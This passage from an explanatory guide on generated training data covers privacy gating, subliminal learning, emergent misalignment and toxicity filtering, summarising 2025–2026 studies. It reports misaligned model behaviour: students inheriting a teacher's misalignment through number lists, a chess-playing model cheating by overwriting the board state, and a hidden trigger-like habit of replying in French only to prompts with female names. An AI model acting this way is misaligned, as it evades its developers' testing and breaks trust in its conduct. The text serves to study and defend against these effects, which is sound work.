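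Other publishers can't rely much on the letter. In comments attached to it, Talus (2026), the EDPB's chair, warned that the measures might not be enough for anonymisation where the legal or practical circumstances differ. Talus added that anonymisation in this case concerns only the person who made the search, and that the GDPR still applies to personal data about anyone else in it. Seed documents can also contain personal data about other people. For example, the teacher's message to the counselling service may also describe her husband's health.

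A gate reduces the number of people who might try to recognise the teacher, but it doesn't make the teacher harder to recognise. It also gives the publisher a contract to enforce and a list of people to contact if someone discovers a problem. It doesn't let the publisher recall a copy that a user has already passed on. A stricter arrangement keeps the data on the publisher's servers, where approved researchers can analyse it but not download it. Limits on bulk exports, which Lermen and colleagues suggest for online platforms, serve a similar purpose.

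Gated access makes most sense for a dataset whose value depends on real people's details, such as therapy conversations modelled on actual patients. It suits general instruction data poorly, because developers publish such data for anyone to train on. For instruction data, it is safer to start from invented people, or to remove unusual events from the seed documents before a model rewrites them.

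## What models learn from data that passed the filters

Generated text can carry statistical traces of the model that wrote it and of the private records that model learned from. Another model trained on the text can pick up the first model's preferences even though the text never mentions them, an effect researchers call subliminal learning.

### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning in 2025. *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The basic experiment has four steps:

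1. The researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers in the requested format.
4. They train another copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists and ask for its favourite animal.

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the student models chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Cloud and colleagues found that traits could pass through code and worked solutions to maths problems.

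In another test, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it behaved in ways its developers would not want. Students trained on its number lists became misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666.

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps explain what models learn from data that passed the filters. If the teacher and student started from the same weights, one small enough training step on any text the teacher generated moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the text is about. But the theorem covers only a single tiny step, so it can't be used to predict how strong the effect will be after thousands of larger ones.

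It also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, where the teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its instructions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes an explanation for this case. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations (the numbers it calculates as it processes text) in a particular direction. Training on the teacher's number lists shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Students trained on a neutral teacher's lists showed little of this shift.

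### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Few developers publish lists of random numbers, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a certain animal and had it repeatedly paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the team discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words associated with the animal. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

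For dolphins and eagles, the team repeated the experiment with sentences that criticised the animal, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The table shows how many percentage points more often the students chose the animal than students of a neutral teacher did:

| | Unrelated sentences | Sentences critical of the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
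| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 | |
| Elephant | 2.6 | |
| Wolf | 2.1 | |

The effect was large for only two of the five animals, and the result for owls could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 nano chose dolphins about 32% of the time before training, so training strengthened an existing preference. The filtering seems to have worked well, since a different model rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that had passed. However, people did not check a random sample for faithfulness, so small differences in meaning may remain.

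The result suggests that when developers have a language model rewrite a dataset to remove abuse or personal information, the model may add traces of its own traits, even if every rewrite is accurate.

### From favourite animals to cheating at chess

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether behaviour more complex than a harmless fondness for dolphins can pass from teacher to student. One teacher had learned to count letters in a list of words, and its student trained on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A second had learned to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A third cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the state of the board. The students of the second and third teachers trained only on lists of numbers.

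In some tests, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens at each position. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a teacher's full set of probabilities as a "richer channel" than text. A published dataset normally contains only the text, so the last column below is the most relevant to it:

| | Before training | Trained on probabilities | Trained on text alone |
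|---|---|---|---|
| Letters counted correctly | 27.3% | | 59.8% |
| French replies to prompts with female names | | 23.5% | 8.5% |
| Chess games with cheating or an attempt at it | 10.9% | 58.3% | |

In the French experiment, the student that learned from text alone needed 4.5 million number lists, 50 times as many as the students that learned from probabilities. The share of its replies in French reached 17.0% late in training, then fell to 8.5%. Students learned a harder skill, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, from probabilities but not from text alone.

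The French behaviour also shows how testing can miss a trait. None of the students replied in French to prompts with male names or no names, so a developer who never tried a female name would not have seen it.

The chess result is the most worrying, but it doesn't show that a published text dataset would have the same effect. It is also imprecise, because each of the three students played only 64 games. Still, students of neutral or randomly altered teachers cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on number lists doesn't cause cheating by itself.

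### Does the student have to be the same model?

Subliminal learning is strongest when the teacher and student come from the same base model. Dubiński and colleagues took answers from the Qwen teacher, which could count letters, and used them to train Nemotron, a model from another family. Nemotron's letter-counting accuracy was 9.8% before training and 9.5% after. It was able to learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

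*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. Feng, Springer and colleagues describe the main example in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). Researchers told a teacher model to love something, such as the United Kingdom, and had it answer ordinary questions. They then removed every answer that a set of rules or a language-model judge linked to the subject. Student models from other families still acquired the preference when trained on the remaining answers.

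Later investigations found subtle traces of the preference in those answers, and people and language models could often identify the preference by reading them. The case therefore looks more like an ordinary filter failure, which a better judge might prevent. But Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different models through number lists, which have no meaning for a judge to detect.

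A dataset's publisher can name the exact model that generated it, even though they can't control which model someone will train on it. Users could then avoid training a model from the same family, or test the generator for unwanted behaviour before training. Gisler and colleagues similarly suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it.

### Is subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA?

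In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on a particular training method. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheaper method, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small addition to each matrix of weights:

```
new weights = original weights + (α / r) × B × A
```

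*B* and *A* are thin matrices, *r* is their rank, and α controls the size of the change. A 4,000 × 4,000 matrix has 16 million weights, but at rank 8, LoRA trains only 64,000 numbers for it.

Nief and colleagues trained each student model on 10,000 number lists. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8, and the preferences for eagles, owls and wolves were strongest at rank 64. The preferences were weaker at much higher or lower ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning.

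Two results count against the argument. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a trait did pass to students under full fine-tuning when the researchers gave it to the teacher by altering its activations instead of its instructions. Feng and colleagues then returned to a teacher given the trait through instructions and tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for each rank. The lowest ranks showed the strongest effect, and the peak in the middle disappeared. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate at every rank, but low ranks need a higher one.

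After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, students acquired a strong preference for cats at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect as adding new examples.

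Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with few examples and many adjustable weights can memorise the lists. With more examples or tighter limits on the changes it can make, adopting the teacher's preference may be the simpler way to match them. The team reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference among students that still wrote coherent text, so its figures show what can happen rather than what is typical. Full fine-tuning clearly doesn't prevent the effect, although the effect then requires more data. Many generated datasets have far more than 500,000 samples.

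This criticism does not apply to another of Nief and colleagues' findings, that how often a student shows a trait can depend on the system prompt. They trained a student on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, using the standard system prompt that introduces the model as Qwen. At rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals with that prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty prompt. Feng and colleagues did not challenge this result, because they tested their students with the same system prompt they had used in training. A developer who checks a trained model for unwanted traits should therefore include tests with the system prompt used in its training.

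### Searching for the samples or the trait

Reading the text won't reveal which number lists carry a preference, but a trained model's weights might. Data attribution estimates how much each training sample contributed to a behaviour. In Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, the simplest method works like this:

1. Take a model that has already acquired a preference, such as one for dogs.
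2. Calculate how its weights would have to change to make the answer "dog" more likely.
3. Calculate how each training sample would change the weights.
4. Give a high score to samples whose changes point in a similar direction to the change for "dog".

The team tested three such methods on three models, with three animals for each. The most reliable, EK-FAC, also accounts for how changes in different weights interact. It worked well for dogs on Qwen2.5-3B, where students trained only on the lowest-scoring samples chose dogs less often than the original model did. It worked much less well for elephants, and on OLMo-3-7B none of the methods could reliably rank whole samples for any animal except dogs. The team found no consistent explanation for these differences.

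The methods did better when they scored individual tokens and the researchers excluded the worst ones from training. This is less useful to a publisher, who would have to release a list of tokens and rely on users to exclude them. Attribution also requires the developer to know the trait, since step 2 needs the answer "dog".

Egan and colleagues tried to remove this requirement. Their method, STIFLE, uses several different datasets from one teacher. The researchers train a separate copy of the same model on each and record how its weights change. If the teacher has a hidden trait, it should affect every copy in much the same way, while the skills each copy learns should vary. The table shows this with invented numbers:

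| Training data | Change due to trait | Change due to skill |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists | 1.1 | 2 |
| News summaries | 0.8 | 6 |
| Maths solutions | 1.1 | 10 |
| Average | 1.0 | 6 |
| Variance | 0.02 | 10.7 |
| Average / variance | 50 | 0.56 |

The average change is mostly skill, but dividing by the variance makes the trait stand out. In practice the researchers don't know which changes belong to the trait, so they use a matrix *S* that records how all the changes vary together:

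```
trait direction = S⁻¹ × average change
```

The researchers then exaggerated the change in that direction to see how the model's behaviour differed. In their tests, the models began mentioning the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Removing the change eliminated the preference without making the models worse at their tasks.

STIFLE can reveal a trait in a teacher, but it doesn't show which samples carry it. It returns a direction even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested it on only one model, with rank-8 LoRA and animal preferences. They gave the teacher the same instruction for every dataset, which helps make the trait consistent, as the method requires. A behaviour that appears only in some conditions, like the French replies, could be harder to find.

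Another technique, "weight lens", needs only one trained model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that weight lens identified nearly every student's trait from the student's weights. Both techniques require a developer to train at least one model on the data, which costs much more than running a filter.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

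Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues found the effect in 2025 after training models on insecure code, and Turner and colleagues then found it across several model families and sizes. Nief and colleagues summarise the research.

Here the fault is in the content and the wording may be civil, so a toxicity classifier would not be expected to flag a login page that stores passwords unprotected or a friendly recommendation of honey for a baby's cough. A security scanner or a doctor could recognise the problem, whereas nobody could find a love of owls by reading a list of numbers. Developers who generate code or advice as training data should therefore check that it is correct, because errors can affect the model's general behaviour as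 well as teach it specific mistakes.

Correct content can have side effects too. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on 19th-century bird names sometimes behaved as if they were living in that century. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training on harmless data weakened a model's refusal of dangerous requests. Even a dataset of correct maths solutions might weaken refusals, so a developer should repeat a model's safety tests after training it on any new dataset.

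One proposed defence against emergent misalignment is to penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour during training. Feng and colleagues cite work in which such a penalty limited bad behaviour to the subject of the training examples. But in their own experiments, penalties on changes to the student model made subliminal learning stronger. A developer who uses a penalty to guard against bad examples could therefore make the model more likely to absorb a hidden preference.

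### Does removing toxic text always help?

Filtering out abuse seems an obvious way to make a model less abusive. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that it can make a model harder to correct later. They trained small models with a billion parameters on the web corpus C4 and added text from the forum 4chan, up to 25% of the data in one version. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100, which Perspective assigned to the models' continuations of ToxiGen texts:

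| | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt that asks for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering here means shifting the model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity. Li and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen little abuse may represent toxicity in much the same way as unrelated concepts, so steering away from it disrupts those too. With more examples, the model may learn a more distinct representation that is easier to suppress. A simple classifier using the models' activations recognised toxic text about one percentage point better on average in a model trained on data with 25% 4chan text.

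The table exaggerates the advantage of strong steering, which damaged the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than the C4 model's. Medium steering of the 4chan model did about as much damage as strong steering of the C4 model. At that level of damage, the 4chan model still scored much better on ToxiGen (8.2 compared with 19.8), but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 compared with 13.3). The models with 4chan text also trained on more text overall, which may explain some of the difference. Perspective misses much polite hostility, so some may remain in the steered models' output.

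In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from a model's training data, and the model withstood up to 10,000 steps of later training meant to teach it that knowledge. They speculate that exposure to bad examples may help a model avoid general tendencies such as toxicity, which don't depend on precise facts. Dangerous technical knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing them can keep a model from learning it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when it targets a broad field of knowledge than a narrower behaviour.

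A filter can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), models were easier to train to refuse medical questions after researchers filtered medical tokens from their training data. Filtering whole documents made this training less effective. The paper cautions that medical text is easier for a model to recognise than toxic text, because the same words can be toxic or harmless depending on context.

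Developers can also add context to harmful text. Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, adding explanations of why certain content was harmful and examples of refusals from the start of training, after 20% or 60% of it, or not at all. With ordinary text generation and no further training, the model that had seen only safe text was the most likely to complete harmful requests. The models that received the explanations after 20% or 60% of training were the safest. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that adding generated documents about well-behaved AI systems improved models' behaviour more than only removing discussion of badly behaved ones.

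These experiments concern pretraining on bulk text. Instruction data and dialogues come later in training, where leaving abuse in the data is harder to justify. When Cheruvu and colleagues trained chatbots on conversations filtered for toxicity, the toxic samples the filter missed could still make the chatbots toxic. Adding generated examples of safe conversation worked much better than filtering alone.

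A filter that deletes every conversation with an abusive user also deletes the examples that could teach a chatbot to answer abuse calmly. It therefore makes sense to screen the user's messages and the assistant's replies separately.
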